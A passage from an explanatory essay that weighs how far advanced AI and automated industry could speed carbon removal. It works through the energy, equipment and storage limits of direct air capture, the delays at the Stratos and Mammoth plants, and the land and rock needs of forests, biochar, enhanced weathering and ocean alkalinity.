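- Data can be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can now.
- People set constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He gives nuclear power as an example of a technology that works but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.
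- Physical laws are absolute.

Mathematics avoids most of these limits. Proving a theorem doesn't require a furnace or a pilot plant, and a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for physical tests. An AI system can try and fail thousands of times in the months that one ageing test takes. AI's proofs of long-open conjectures are good evidence that AI could greatly shorten the time for thinking and design, but much weaker evidence that it could shorten the 13 years of physical work.

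Amodei expects the limits to slow AI heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around all of them except physical laws. New laboratory methods, for instance, might replace slow experiments on animals. He also thinks that some past delays came from a lack of insight. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He argues that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His evidence comes from biology, and it isn't clear that carbon capture has as many overlooked ideas.

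Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter questions how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes can't be sped up or avoided. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues the opposite, that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than he expects.

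Instead of spending three years proving that a sorbent lasts three years, engineers could design one cheap enough for the plant's owner to replace every month. A one-month test would then be enough, but the owner would need 36 times as much sorbent over three years. This would replace a long wait with a need for more manufacturing, which robot factories could help meet if an industrial explosion happened. So the LessWrong reply is probably right about many individual bottlenecks, but some of the ways around them need a lot more material and energy, which intelligence alone does not supply.

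### Learning by doing

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law has since fitted many other products, including solar panels. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the nth is

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−b),

where a larger b means faster learning. With b at 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Ten doublings, from one plant to 1,024, would then cut it by almost 90%.

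The law gives the number of doublings but not how long each one takes. Ten doublings take 20 years if each needs a new generation of plants that takes two years to build and run, but only five years if small factory-made units allow a new generation every six months. Building all 1,024 plants at once from the first design would be even faster, but they would all share its faults.

People also buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper, so the correlation between rising production and falling costs does not prove that production caused the whole fall. Some of the fall may have come from research that would have happened anyway, and AI could speed up that research without anyone building extra plants.

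Simulation can replace the rest only where engineers already understand the machine well enough. Software can compare thousands of fan layouts because the physics of airflow is well understood, but it can't reveal that a supplier's seals crack in cold weather if nobody has recorded that failure. The Gradient adds that much practical knowledge is tacit (skilled people have it but have never written it down) and that AI may have to learn by working in the real world. But once one plant had found the cracked seal, AI could change the design and warn every other plant the same day. Each plant would then yield more lessons than it does now, so costs might fall faster with each doubling.

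Fusion would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, and AI can speed up the research where physicists already have good models. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained an AI controller in a simulator, then used it to shape the hot gas, or plasma, in a real fusion machine. The controller worked because physicists had spent decades building and testing the models behind the simulator. They know much less about plasma heated mostly by its own fusion reactions, which a power plant would need, and they need new machines to study it.

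Fusion reactors take a long time to build. In 2024 the managers of ITER, the international reactor under construction in southern France, postponed the start of research to 2034 and the first runs with the fuel intended for power plants to 2039. Private companies plan to move much faster, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. Even if AI solved the remaining physics next year, builders would still have to construct a first plant, run it and then build many more.

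### What existing AI could cut

Some estimates of what AI could do for the climate assume no breakthroughs. Stern and colleagues calculate that existing kinds of AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, roughly 6 to 10% of today's total. (CO2 equivalent counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect.) The estimate covers power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce about half of global emissions.

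The study rates clean products on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, then estimates their market share from those ratings and the history of similar technologies. It compares the share in 2035 with and without AI, and adds gains from using equipment more efficiently. In the power sector, better forecasting and grid management raise the output of wind and solar farms by up to 20%, which cuts emissions by 1.8 Gt a year. AI hardly speeds up the adoption of wind and solar, because they are already cheap and attractive.

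In transport, shared vehicles save about 0.4 Gt. Cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers together save only about 0.2 Gt, although batteries are a standard example of what AI might discover. Savings from meat and dairy substitutes range from 0.9 to 3.0 Gt and account for most of the uncertainty. The top of that range requires substitutes to reach 27 to 50% of the market, so it depends on what people choose to eat as well as on better proteins. The estimate leaves out rebound effects, such as people driving more because travel has become cheaper.

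The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a lower estimate for a different set of uses, a cut of 1.4 Gt of CO2 in 2035 if existing applications spread widely through industry, transport and buildings. For example, better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of their energy use, and more efficient driving and routes can save 5 to 10%. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change “overstated”* (2025) quotes the agency's figure of around 5% of energy-related emissions and its judgement that this is "far smaller than what is needed". At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2, ten years of cuts at 1.4 Gt a year would avoid about 0.006°C.

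Neither estimate is a ceiling on what advanced AI could do, because both leave out new inventions or count only a few of them. They are more useful as evidence about adoption. The IEA warns that even existing applications lack the momentum to ensure they spread, and that their effect could be marginal. An article by IEA staff in the Italian energy publication RiEnergia reports that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies focused on AI. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a later IEA survey in which energy companies blamed a lack of digital skills, fragmented data, security concerns and weak policy support. Advanced AI could supply the skills and sort out much of the data, but companies and governments would still have to decide to use it.

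## Direct air capture: energy, equipment and storage

Direct air capture probably suits an automated industry better than any other way of removing CO2. A plant needs no farmers and little land, and factories could make most of its parts. The remaining limits are mostly physical, because the plant must separate a very dilute gas from an enormous volume of air, and there must be enough room underground to store it.

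### How the plants work

Only about 428 of every million molecules in air are CO2. A capture plant can extract them with a solid or liquid that binds CO2 and later releases it.

The Swiss company Climeworks uses a solid sorbent at Mammoth, its plant in Iceland. *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick and Chatterton, 2026) describes how the plant removes the captured CO2 from the sorbent. When the sorbent in one compartment is full, a door seals the compartment, a pump creates a vacuum, and waste heat from a geothermal power station warms the compartment to about 100°C. The CO2 then flows to a compressor.

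Many solid sorbents contain amines, nitrogen compounds that bind CO2 even at its low concentration in air. *The Hidden Energy Bill of Direct Air Capture* (Khan, 2026) describes a trade-off in designing these sorbents. A material that binds CO2 strongly needs a lot of heat to release it, while one that binds it weakly captures less. Humid air increases the heat needed because the sorbent also takes up water, which the plant has to drive off.

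Stratos, a much larger plant that the oil company Occidental Petroleum is building in West Texas, uses a liquid instead. The standard version of this process has four steps:

1. Fans blow air across sheets wet with potassium hydroxide solution, which turns the CO2 into dissolved potassium carbonate.
2. In a pellet reactor, calcium hydroxide reacts with the potassium carbonate. This forms grains of calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone, and restores the potassium hydroxide.
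3. A kiln heats the grains to about 900°C, so that they release their CO2 and become quicklime.
4. Water turns the quicklime back into calcium hydroxide for the pellet reactor.

The liquid process uses cheap, common chemicals and has no solid sorbent to wear out. But it needs a furnace, usually fired by natural gas, whereas a solid sorbent needs heating only to about the temperature of boiling water.

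### The least energy that could do the job

Gases mix by themselves, but separating them takes work. The minimum is easiest to see with an imaginary membrane that lets only CO2 through. If x is the fraction of air that is CO2, the gas on the far side of the membrane has a pressure of x atmospheres. To turn it into pure CO2 at ordinary pressure, a piston has to compress it from x atmospheres to one. If the piston moves slowly and the temperature stays constant, the work per mole (a fixed number of molecules, which for CO2 weighs 44 grams) is

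W = RT ln(1/x),

where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 25°C, RT is 2.48 kilojoules (kJ). With x at 0.000428, ln(1/x) is 7.76, so W is about 19 kJ per mole. A tonne of CO2 contains about 22,700 moles, which brings the minimum to 0.44 gigajoules (GJ), or about 120 kilowatt-hours (kWh). An American home uses that much electricity in about four days.

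A real plant removes only part of the CO2 from the air, and the last molecules take more energy to capture than the first because the remaining air contains less CO2. Removing half the CO2 raises the minimum energy per tonne captured by about 4%. No sorbent can beat this limit, including one designed by AI.

The minimum work needed to capture CO2 grows only logarithmically as the gas becomes more dilute. Exhaust from a coal plant is about 12% CO2, some 280 times as concentrated as air, but the minimum work for air is less than four times as large. Most of the energy that capture plants use today could therefore be avoided in principle.

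### What plants use, and what better design could save

Khan cites an estimate by House and colleagues that ordinary industrial separations achieve 5 to 40% of the ideal efficiency, while air capture achieves less than 5%. That implies about 400 kJ per mole of CO2, or 2,500 kWh per tonne. A liquid-solvent design by Keith and colleagues uses either 8.81 GJ of natural gas per tonne, or 5.25 GJ of gas plus 366 kWh of electricity, and the second option totals about 1,800 kWh. *Electrochemical Solutions for Direct Air Capture Challenges* (Nazakat, 2026) gives 7.2 to 9.5 GJ of heat per tonne for conventional solid sorbents, or 2,000 to 2,600 kWh.

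These are estimates and design figures. Measurements from working plants would be better evidence, but companies tend to keep them secret, and the figures for heat, electricity and sorbent use are redacted in the published audit of Mammoth. A plant that keeps stopping and starting probably uses more energy per tonne than it was designed to use.

The totals also add heat and electricity together, though a unit of electricity is worth more than a unit of heat. A heat pump can deliver perhaps two units of heat at 100°C for each unit of electricity, so a solid-sorbent plant could get its 7.2 to 9.5 GJ of heat from 3.6 to 4.8 GJ of electricity. If the plant is beside a source of waste heat, as Mammoth is, it needs even less electricity. Neither option works for a kiln at 900°C.

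The liquid process has less room for improvement than its total energy use suggests. Breaking calcium carbonate into quicklime and CO2 absorbs 178 kJ per mole, or 4.0 GJ per tonne of CO2, and the design by Keith and colleagues uses only 5.25 GJ of gas per tonne, plus some electricity. A better kiln might save a quarter of the fuel. Bigger savings would require a different chemical reaction, and finding one is the kind of research problem where advanced AI should help most.

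Nazakat describes two attempts from 2026. Shen and colleagues attached amines to a graphene aerogel, a very light carbon sponge that conducts electricity. Ordinary sorbents need two amine groups to hold each CO2 molecule, while theirs needed about 1.1 in tests with pure CO2. They released the gas by running a current through the sponge to warm it to 80°C, which took 3.4 GJ per tonne of CO2. That is less than half the conventional figure, but all of it is electricity. Compared with a conventional sorbent heated by a heat pump, the saving would be about 5 to 30%. Liu and colleagues captured CO2 in an alkaline solution and used electricity to regenerate the liquid, which avoids the need for a kiln. They reported a threefold improvement on earlier work, but their measure also counts how fast the equipment captures CO2, so it can't be compared directly with the aerogel's energy figure.

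A whole plant also has to move air and compress the CO2 it captures. A cubic metre of air holds about 0.77 grams of CO2, so a tonne is spread through 1.3 million cubic metres. A plant that captures 70% of the CO2 must process 1.9 million cubic metres to collect a tonne. The energy needed to move this air is its volume multiplied by the pressure drop across the equipment, divided by the efficiency of the fans. With a pressure drop of 100 pascals, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and fans that are 60% efficient, this is about 90 kWh per tonne of CO2. Compressing the tonne for burial takes roughly another 100 kWh.

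Suppose AI designed a process that reached 40% of the ideal efficiency, the top of the range for industrial separations. The separation would take 300 kWh per tonne of CO2 and the whole plant about 500 kWh, a quarter of what today's designs need. That target is optimistic because the most efficient separations start with much more concentrated mixtures.

### Ten gigatonnes a year

In the most ambitious emissions scenarios, all removal methods together reach 8.75 Gt a year by 2050. The table shows what removing 10 Gt a year by direct air capture alone would require if electricity supplied all the energy. The world now generates roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year.

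| Energy per tonne | Electricity for 10 Gt a year | Share of current world generation |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kWh (physical minimum) | 1,200 TWh | 4% |
| 500 kWh (optimistic future design) | 5,000 TWh | 16% |
| 2,000 kWh (typical of today's designs) | 20,000 TWh | 63% |
| 2,500 kWh (House and colleagues' estimate) | 25,000 TWh | 78% |

With today's designs, capturing 10 Gt of CO2 a year would take about 20,000 TWh, or five-eighths of the world's electricity. Better research could plausibly cut that share to about a sixth, which would still be more than most countries generate. An industrial explosion would reduce the share far more. If electricity generation grew 16-fold in ten years, the low end of the range implied by Binder's model, 20,000 TWh would be only 4% of it, and a better sorbent would be unnecessary.

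The power would have to be clean. Khan points out that 400 kJ is close to the useful work a gas-fired power station produces for each mole of CO2 it emits. If a capture plant needed that much energy per mole captured and ran on such a station, the station would emit about as much CO2 as the plant removed, unless the station's exhaust were captured too.

Stratos should capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year, so capturing 10 Gt a year would take 20,000 plants of its size. Occidental originally expected to spend about $1.3 billion on it. At that price, 20,000 plants would cost $26 trillion, a little under a quarter of the world's yearly output, though the price would surely fall a lot before anyone had built that many.

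Because CO2 is so dilute in air, the equipment also has a minimum size. If air moves through a plant at 1.5 metres a second, each square metre of opening handles about 47 million cubic metres a year, enough to yield 25 tonnes of CO2. A plant the size of Stratos therefore needs about 20,000 square metres of opening, or a wall 20 metres high and a kilometre long. For 10 Gt a year, the wall would be 20,000 kilometres long, half the distance round the Earth. Moving the air faster would shrink the wall but increase the pressure drop and the fans' energy use. Manufacturing this much equipment would be a large task for an economy without robots, but not for one with them.

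Solid-sorbent plants would also need a steady supply of new sorbent. If a kilogram collects 44 grams of CO2 per cycle and lasts for 5,000 cycles, it captures 220 kilograms over its life, so each tonne of CO2 uses up about 4.5 kilograms of sorbent. Capturing 10 Gt a year would therefore take 45 million tonnes of sorbent a year, roughly a tenth of the world's production of plastics. Climeworks has reported a tenfold longer sorbent life in the laboratory, according to ESG Today's *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant*. If plants achieved the same in operation, they would need only 4.5 million tonnes a year.

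### The record at Stratos and Mammoth

These calculations assume that plants open on time and work well, which neither of the two leading plants has done. Occidental began building Stratos in May 2023 and planned to start it at the end of 2024 (Hiar, *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*, 2026). By May 2026 the company had finished building the second half of the plant and had tested the first. Occidental said that the capture technology "performed as expected" but that engineers then found a fault in "non-process components" (Occidental Petroleum, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

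Three months later the repair was going well, according to Occidental Petroleum's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Full commissioning, which tests the whole plant, would begin around the end of 2026, and normal operation would follow in 2027. By early December there was no report that Stratos had started. It will be at least two years late on a schedule that originally allowed about 20 months.

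Occidental has an interest in telling investors that the technology works. But if its account is right, the fault was in the ordinary industrial equipment around the new process, where engineers have the most experience. Better AI might have caught the fault in the design drawings or during an inspection, but replacing the parts would still have taken time.

Mammoth has had more trouble, because its capture units caught less CO2 than expected in Iceland's harsh weather. Climeworks opened the plant in May 2024 with 12 of its planned 72 capture containers. *Climeworks Mammoth* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that the company stopped expanding the plant and spent 18 months measuring and rebuilding. It used data from the plant to change the sorbent's recipe, and altered the machinery so that the containers broke down less.

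Two rebuilt containers have run for six months at their design rate of 1.37 tonnes of CO2 a day each. At that rate, the plant's planned 72 containers would capture 36,000 tonnes a year, the capacity Climeworks advertised. In the first half of 2026, the plant removed 675 tonnes net of its own emissions, up from 119 tonnes in the same months of 2025. At that pace it would remove 1,350 tonnes in a year, less than 4% of the advertised capacity. Most of the shortfall is due to the 60 missing containers, but the 12 existing ones are also running well below their combined design rate of 6,000 tonnes a year.

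Net removal rose fivefold, while the machines' throughput, according to ESG Today, little more than doubled. This is probably partly because some of a plant's emissions stay the same however much it captures. Hardwick and Chatterton found that in September and October 2025 Mammoth stored 124.0 tonnes of CO2 from the air, while its operation emitted 41.7 tonnes, mainly from heat, electricity, sorbent and water use, leaving a net removal of 82.3 tonnes. If the plant had stored twice as much with the same emissions, net removal would have been two and a half times as high. For the same reason, when a fault reduces capture, net removal falls by a larger proportion than capture does.

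Climeworks plans to rebuild the other ten containers by the end of 2026 and to start testing its next generation of equipment early in 2027. It has set no date for the remaining 60. When Mammoth opened, the company aimed for a capacity of a million tonnes a year by 2030 and a billion by 2050, according to JPT's *Carbon capture and storage*. Getting from 1,350 tonnes to a billion in 24 years would require doubling about every 15 months. Binder's robot economy could grow at that rate, but few industries have grown that fast for so long.

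### Engineering delays and money delays

Engineering explains why Mammoth underperformed. Latitude Media's *On the ground at Climeworks biggest DAC project* reports that Climeworks paid for the plant with its own equity and had sold around a third of the capacity before it announced the project. Its chief operating officer, Doug Chan, said that the biggest challenge was always the technical risk of the containers. Money still affected the engineering. Jan Wurzbacher, a co-founder, told Bloomberg that when the company built Mammoth, the industry and its investors wanted as much volume as possible at almost any price. Putting volume first is a poor way to develop a machine whose faults appear only in use.

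AI and robots could have shortened those 18 months by comparing many sorbent recipes at once, rebuilding containers in days and testing them in artificial storms before shipping them to Iceland. They would still have needed to test the containers through an Icelandic winter to check the result.

Money matters more for the plants that should come next. Climeworks cut a fifth of its staff in 2025. Occidental's spending on low-carbon projects is due to fall by about $400 million as Stratos moves into operation. Its chief executive, Richard Jackson, said that partners and the market would have to help pay for further development. He was more enthusiastic about capturing CO2 from the power stations that supply data centres, which would avoid emissions but not remove CO2 from the air. Occidental also wants to use CO2 to push more oil out of old fields.

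Edwards and colleagues report that, across all novel removal methods, developers have built only 20% of the capacity they planned in recent years. That figure doesn't separate technical failures from a lack of customers, but prices suggest that a lack of customers explains much of the shortfall. When Mammoth opened, Wurzbacher put its cost closer to $1,000 than $100 a tonne and hoped that future plants would approach $300 to $350 by 2030, according to Canary Media's *World’s largest ‘direct air capture’ plant starts sucking CO2 from the sky*. Climeworks says it has since halved Mammoth's operating costs per tonne, which exclude the cost of building the plant. Cheaper machines would attract more buyers, but even at $100 a tonne, removing 10 Gt a year would cost $1 trillion annually.

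### Room underground

The usual plan is to compress the captured CO2 and inject it into porous rock more than 800 metres down, below a layer that gas can't pass through. At that depth the pressure keeps CO2 almost as dense as a liquid, at roughly 700 kilograms per cubic metre. Storing ten gigatonnes a year would fill about 14 cubic kilometres of pore space annually, two and a half times the volume of oil the world pumps out of the ground.

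The rock's pores are already full of salty water. Injected CO2 has to push this water aside or squeeze it, which raises the pressure. Too much pressure can crack the sealing layer or make a nearby fault slip and cause earthquakes, so operators have to keep it below a safe limit.

A sealed layer of sandstone 100 kilometres square and 100 metres thick, with pores making up a fifth of its volume, shows how tight that limit can be. It contains 200 cubic kilometres of water. If the pressure can safely rise by 50 atmospheres, the water and rock compress by about 0.5% of the pore volume, which makes room for one cubic kilometre of CO2, or 0.7 Gt. Storing 10 Gt a year would fill about 14 such formations annually. Many real formations are partly open at the edges, so water can move away and they hold more, but the pressure takes time to spread.

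One of the best wells, at Sleipner under the North Sea, has injected up to about a million tonnes of CO2 a year since 1996. Storing 10 Gt a year at that rate would take 10,000 wells. A smaller American project is probably closer to what a modest site can store. BKV (2026), an energy company, announced that its Eagle Ford facility in Texas had begun to bury about 90,000 tonnes a year from a gas-processing plant through one well, 18 months after the decision to invest. Storing 10 Gt a year would take 110,000 wells at that rate, although the gas plant's supply of CO2 may be limiting how much this well injects.

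Drilling that many wells is feasible even without robots, since the oil and gas industry drills tens of thousands a year. Pressure is the harder constraint. Wells in the same formation all raise its pressure, so doubling their number can add much less than double the capacity. At Norway's Snøhvit field, pressure rose faster than engineers had predicted, and after three years the operator had to move injection to another layer. The Gorgon project in Western Australia was designed to bury up to four million tonnes a year, but in recent years it has buried less than half that, largely because of problems with the system that removes water to relieve the pressure.

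Operators can make room for CO2 by pumping out a cubic metre of water for every cubic metre of CO2 they inject. With enough machines and energy this would work on a large scale, but they would have to dispose of 14 cubic kilometres of brine a year. AI could interpret seismic surveys and choose well sites much faster than geologists do now. But it can't tell whether water will drain from a formation if nobody has measured the rock, and the surest way to measure it is to inject for months or years and watch the pressure.

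Mammoth avoids some of these problems. Its storage partner, Carbfix, injects CO2 dissolved in water into basalt, a volcanic rock, at a depth of at least 350 metres. The solution is heavier than the surrounding water, so it sinks. It also dissolves calcium, magnesium and iron out of the rock, and these combine with the CO2 to form solid minerals within about two years. But the method uses roughly 25 tonnes of water per tonne of CO2. Storing 10 Gt a year this way would take 250 cubic kilometres of water, about 6% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year, unless seawater proved a good substitute.

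Matthew Gidden and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2025 that the world's sedimentary basins could hold almost 12,000 Gt of CO2. They excluded places where storage would be risky or impractical, such as earthquake zones, densely populated areas and deep water. That left a prudent limit of about 1,460 Gt, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 Gt. Storing 10 Gt a year would reach that limit in 146 years. Cooling from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would take about 660 Gt of storage, though power stations and factories that bury their own CO2 could use up the space first. Undoing all the warming that CO2 has caused would mean burying about 2,760 Gt, nearly twice the central estimate. That would require storing CO2 in other forms or proving that many of the excluded sites are safe.

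## Removal with land, rock and oceans

Forests, weathering rock and seawater already take CO2 out of the air. Removal methods that build on these processes need much less machinery and energy than direct air capture, and many of them don't need underground storage. But they need enormous amounts of land, rock or plant matter, and they depend on how fast trees grow, minerals dissolve and seawater mixes.

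### Forests

A growing tree turns CO2 into wood. *We should install a thermostat on the Earth*, an optimistic essay from The Roots of Progress, puts the CO2 removed by planted forest at 4 to 40 tonnes per hectare a year. At 10 tonnes per hectare, removing 1 Gt a year would take 100 million hectares, about the area of Egypt.

Robots could plant that many trees within a few years, but the trees would need decades to grow. Their uptake usually slows after 30 to 50 years. To keep removing CO2, people would then have to cut the wood, store it where it can't rot, and replant. Trees on 950 million hectares, about the area of the Sahara, would take up 380 Gt of CO2 over 40 years if each hectare took up 10 tonnes a year. That would cool the planet by about 0.17°C. If a third of the land needed irrigation, global freshwater use would rise by about a quarter.

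Even 0.17°C is a high estimate, because forests are darker than grassland or snow and absorb more sunlight. They can also lose the carbon they store. After 40 years, 100 million hectares would hold about 40 Gt of CO2. If fire, drought or logging destroyed 1% of the forest each year, up to 0.4 Gt a year would return to the air until new trees replaced the old ones. Smith and colleagues note that the models behind today's figure of 2.2 Gt a year leave out natural disturbances, so the real figure is probably lower.

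The first limit is how much land people are willing to leave under trees. Edwards and colleagues estimate that forests could sustainably remove up to 2.2 Gt a year on top of current removal, though individual estimates range from under 0.1 to 8.9 Gt. Forests are among the most limited removal methods but also among the cheapest, with most costs between $5 and $53 a tonne.

### Bioenergy and biochar

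Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) also uses plants to take up CO2. A power station burns the plant matter, or a distillery ferments it, and the operator buries the CO2 released. A plantation that yields 10 tonnes of dry matter per hectare per year takes up about 18 tonnes of CO2 per hectare per year, because half of dry plant matter is carbon. If the power station captures 90% of that, removing 1 Gt a year requires about 60 million hectares, roughly the area of Ukraine, before counting emissions from farming and transport.

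Producers make biochar by heating plant matter with little oxygen until it becomes charcoal, which decays slowly in soil. They made 0.54 million tonnes in 2025, which Smith and colleagues estimate stored 1.46 million tonnes of CO2, or 2.7 tonnes per tonne of biochar. At that rate, storing one gigatonne of CO2 a year would take 370 million tonnes of biochar, nearly 700 times current production. It would also take over a billion tonnes of dry plant matter, about twice as much as BECCS would need, because roughly half the carbon escapes during heating.

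Automated factories could build the kilns and power stations, but plant matter would run short first, since farmers, fuel makers and chemical companies want the same crops and land. Edwards and colleagues cite a recent estimate that plantations could support only 0.1 to 0.9 Gt of BECCS a year if existing farmland stayed in use for food. Biochar might reach 2.7 Gt sustainably, mostly from residues and waste, but the two figures can't simply be added because both methods use some of the same material.

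Better food technology could ease this limit. Livestock and their feed occupy around three-quarters of the world's farmland, or some 3.7 billion hectares. If meat and dairy substitutes freed a tenth of this land, and all of that tenth could grow energy crops at the yield above, BECCS could remove about 6 Gt a year. Much pasture is too dry or steep for energy crops, and people would have to choose the substitutes. Still, freeing farmland is probably the best way for advanced AI to increase removal by plants, and it doesn't require changing the plants.

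### Crushed rock on farmland

Rain absorbs CO2 and becomes a weak acid, which slowly dissolves silicate rocks such as basalt. For a simple calcium silicate the reaction is

CaSiO₃ + 2CO₂ + 3H₂O → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + H₄SiO₄.

The carbon ends up in bicarbonate (HCO₃⁻), which rivers carry to the sea, where it can stay dissolved for thousands of years. If the calcium later forms solid carbonate, half the CO2 returns to the air. Enhanced weathering speeds up the reaction by grinding the rock, which exposes more surface to the acid, and spreading it on fields.

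*Uncertainties in the application of enhanced rock weathering for climate-change mitigation* (Schiedung, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical figure of 0.30 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of basalt and similar rocks, so removing a tonne of CO2 takes 3.3 tonnes of rock. But not all the rock dissolves soon enough to be useful, and some of the captured carbon escapes on its way to the sea. For *Expert elicitation on agricultural enhanced weathering reveals carbon dioxide removal potential*, Buma, Dietzen and colleagues asked specialists how much of the potential removal would last in the American Midwest. The average answers ranged from 27 to 39%, depending on the material. If only a third lasts, removing a tonne of CO2 takes 10 tonnes of rock.

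The table shows what removing 1 Gt a year would take in both cases, assuming each truck carries 30 tonnes and makes two trips a day for 300 days a year.

| For 1 Gt of CO2 a year | All potential removal lasts | One-third lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 3.3 Gt | 10 Gt |
| Share of the 21 Gt of rock crushed today | 16% | 48% |
| Electricity to process the rock | 72 TWh | 215 TWh |
| Truckloads | 110 million | 330 million |
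| Trucks | 185,000 | 560,000 |
| Cropland at 40 tonnes per hectare | 83 million hectares | 250 million hectares |
| Cropland at 10 tonnes per hectare | 330 million hectares | 1,000 million hectares |

The electricity figures use about 21.5 TWh per gigatonne of rock, from *Transforming US agriculture for carbon removal with enhanced weathering* (Beerling, Kantzas and colleagues, 2025). Even 215 TWh is about a tenth of what today's direct air capture designs would use to remove the same amount of carbon dioxide. Half a million trucks is fewer than the world's factories build in a year. An automated industry could quarry and haul the rock fairly easily.

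The second column may be slightly too pessimistic, because the figure of 0.30 already allows for some losses. Beerling and colleagues model American rock use rising to 2 Gt a year by 2070, when it would remove 0.49 Gt of CO2 a year, or about one tonne for every four tonnes of rock. They expect removal to rise over decades as each year's basalt adds to what remains from earlier applications, and they note that building the industry could itself take decades.

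Finding suitable rock and enough fields is harder than moving the rock. Schiedung and colleagues estimate that the fine dust quarries now produce could remove only about 0.15 Gt of CO2 a year, so larger amounts would require new mines. They also found that only 13% of the samples in a global rock database could remove at least 0.30 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of rock and contained less than 100 parts per million of nickel, roughly the European limit for material spread on farmland. AI could help geologists find more of this rock, but farmers would still have to accept it. The Thünen Institute (2026), a German research body, notes that farmers who use rock powder now spread less than a tonne per hectare. Spreading 40 tonnes per hectare each year for fifty years would add 2,000 tonnes per hectare, about half the weight of the top 30 centimetres of soil, though some would dissolve.

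### What happens in real fields

Field trials have removed less CO2 than these calculations suggest. *Enhanced weathering for carbon dioxide removal* (Munir, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials since 2022 have removed between 0.01 and 2 tonnes per hectare a year. Even at 2 tonnes, removing 1 Gt a year would take 500 million hectares, almost a third of the world's cropland. *Enhanced weathering in the US Corn Belt delivers carbon removal* describes a long trial that found reproducible removal and better harvests. But *Evidence for carbon dioxide removal via enhanced rock weathering with steel slag* (Maxbauer, Milliken and colleagues, 2026) reports that spreading about 25 tonnes of basalt per hectare in Minnesota produced no significant change in the soil or its water after three years. Steel slag did work where the soil was acidic.

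The Minnesota basalt was coarse, mostly sand-sized, so finer grinding might have helped. But even finely ground rock dissolves slowly in dry soil, and iron minerals can coat the grains. Schiedung and colleagues cite British estimates that basalt dissolves 5 to 25 times more slowly in fields than under the best conditions.

The dissolved minerals then have to get through the soil. Jessen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Subsoil acidity causes long delays in inorganic carbon sequestration by Enhanced Weathering*, studied a sandy Danish field that farmers had long treated with lime. Lime also produces bicarbonate as it dissolves, so the field serves as a long experiment in weathering. Rainwater takes about a year to sink to the groundwater five metres down, but after about a century of liming, the bicarbonate had moved down only two metres.

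The reason is that acidic subsoil holds aluminium, which swaps places with the calcium in the water. The freed aluminium reacts with water to form a solid and releases acid. The acid turns the bicarbonate back into CO2, which rises to the surface. This goes on until calcium has replaced the aluminium at that depth, so the bicarbonate advances at

v_front = v_water / (1 + dq/dc),

where dq is the extra calcium and magnesium the soil takes up as the front passes and dc is the extra amount dissolved in the water. Water moves down at 5 metres a year, but dq is roughly 60 to 170 times dc, so the front moves only 3 to 9 centimetres a year. It will need another 35 to 100 years to reach the groundwater.

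Jessen and colleagues studied one site, and the front would move faster with more rain, richer water or a soil that holds less aluminium. AI could help developers find better fields. But acidic soil also dissolves rock fastest, so the fields where basalt dissolves soonest may be among the slowest to remove any CO₂. For the same reason, measuring how much rock has dissolved can overstate removal. *Weathering without realizing inorganic CO₂ removal revealed through base cation monitoring* (Vienne, Frings and colleagues, 2026) also describes basalt that weathered without the expected removal of inorganic carbon.

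The specialists surveyed by Buma and colleagues put the most likely global potential of weathering at 0.2 to 0.7 Gt a year on average, depending on the material, with basalt highest. An analysis described in *Spreading crushed rock on farms could have a big effect on emissions* (Luhn and Le Page, 2026) gives a higher estimate of up to 1.1 Gt a year by 2100. Weathering is therefore a plausible part of climate repair, but 1 Gt a year is near the top of these estimates, and rapid repair would need many times that.

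### Alkaline minerals in the sea

Ocean alkalinity enhancement adds an alkaline mineral directly to seawater rather than to soil. The mineral turns dissolved CO2 into bicarbonate. This lowers the amount of dissolved CO2 in the surface water, so the water absorbs more from the air. It also makes the water less acidic.

A tonne of olivine, a magnesium-rich silicate, can take up 1.25 tonnes of CO2 if it dissolves completely, so removing 1 Gt of CO2 a year would take at least 0.8 Gt of rock a year. The Roots of Progress puts the grinding energy at about 80 kWh and the total cost at perhaps $10 per tonne of CO2. Edwards and colleagues report a much higher cost of $100 to $150 for ocean alkalinity methods generally, and note that the cheapest approaches are also among the most uncertain and the hardest to verify. Olivine usually contains a lot of nickel, and grains that sink before they dissolve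 add no alkalinity to the surface water.

Lime dissolves much faster. One tonne can take up about 1.3 tonnes of CO2, so removing 1 Gt a year would require about 770 million tonnes of lime annually, nearly twice current world production. Making lime from limestone releases about 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of lime, which kiln operators would have to capture and bury. Transport would be manageable, since about 300 ships, each carrying 50,000 tonnes a week, could spread either mineral. They would have to release it slowly over wide areas, because a high concentration can harm marine life and make carbonate form in the water, which undoes some of the removal.

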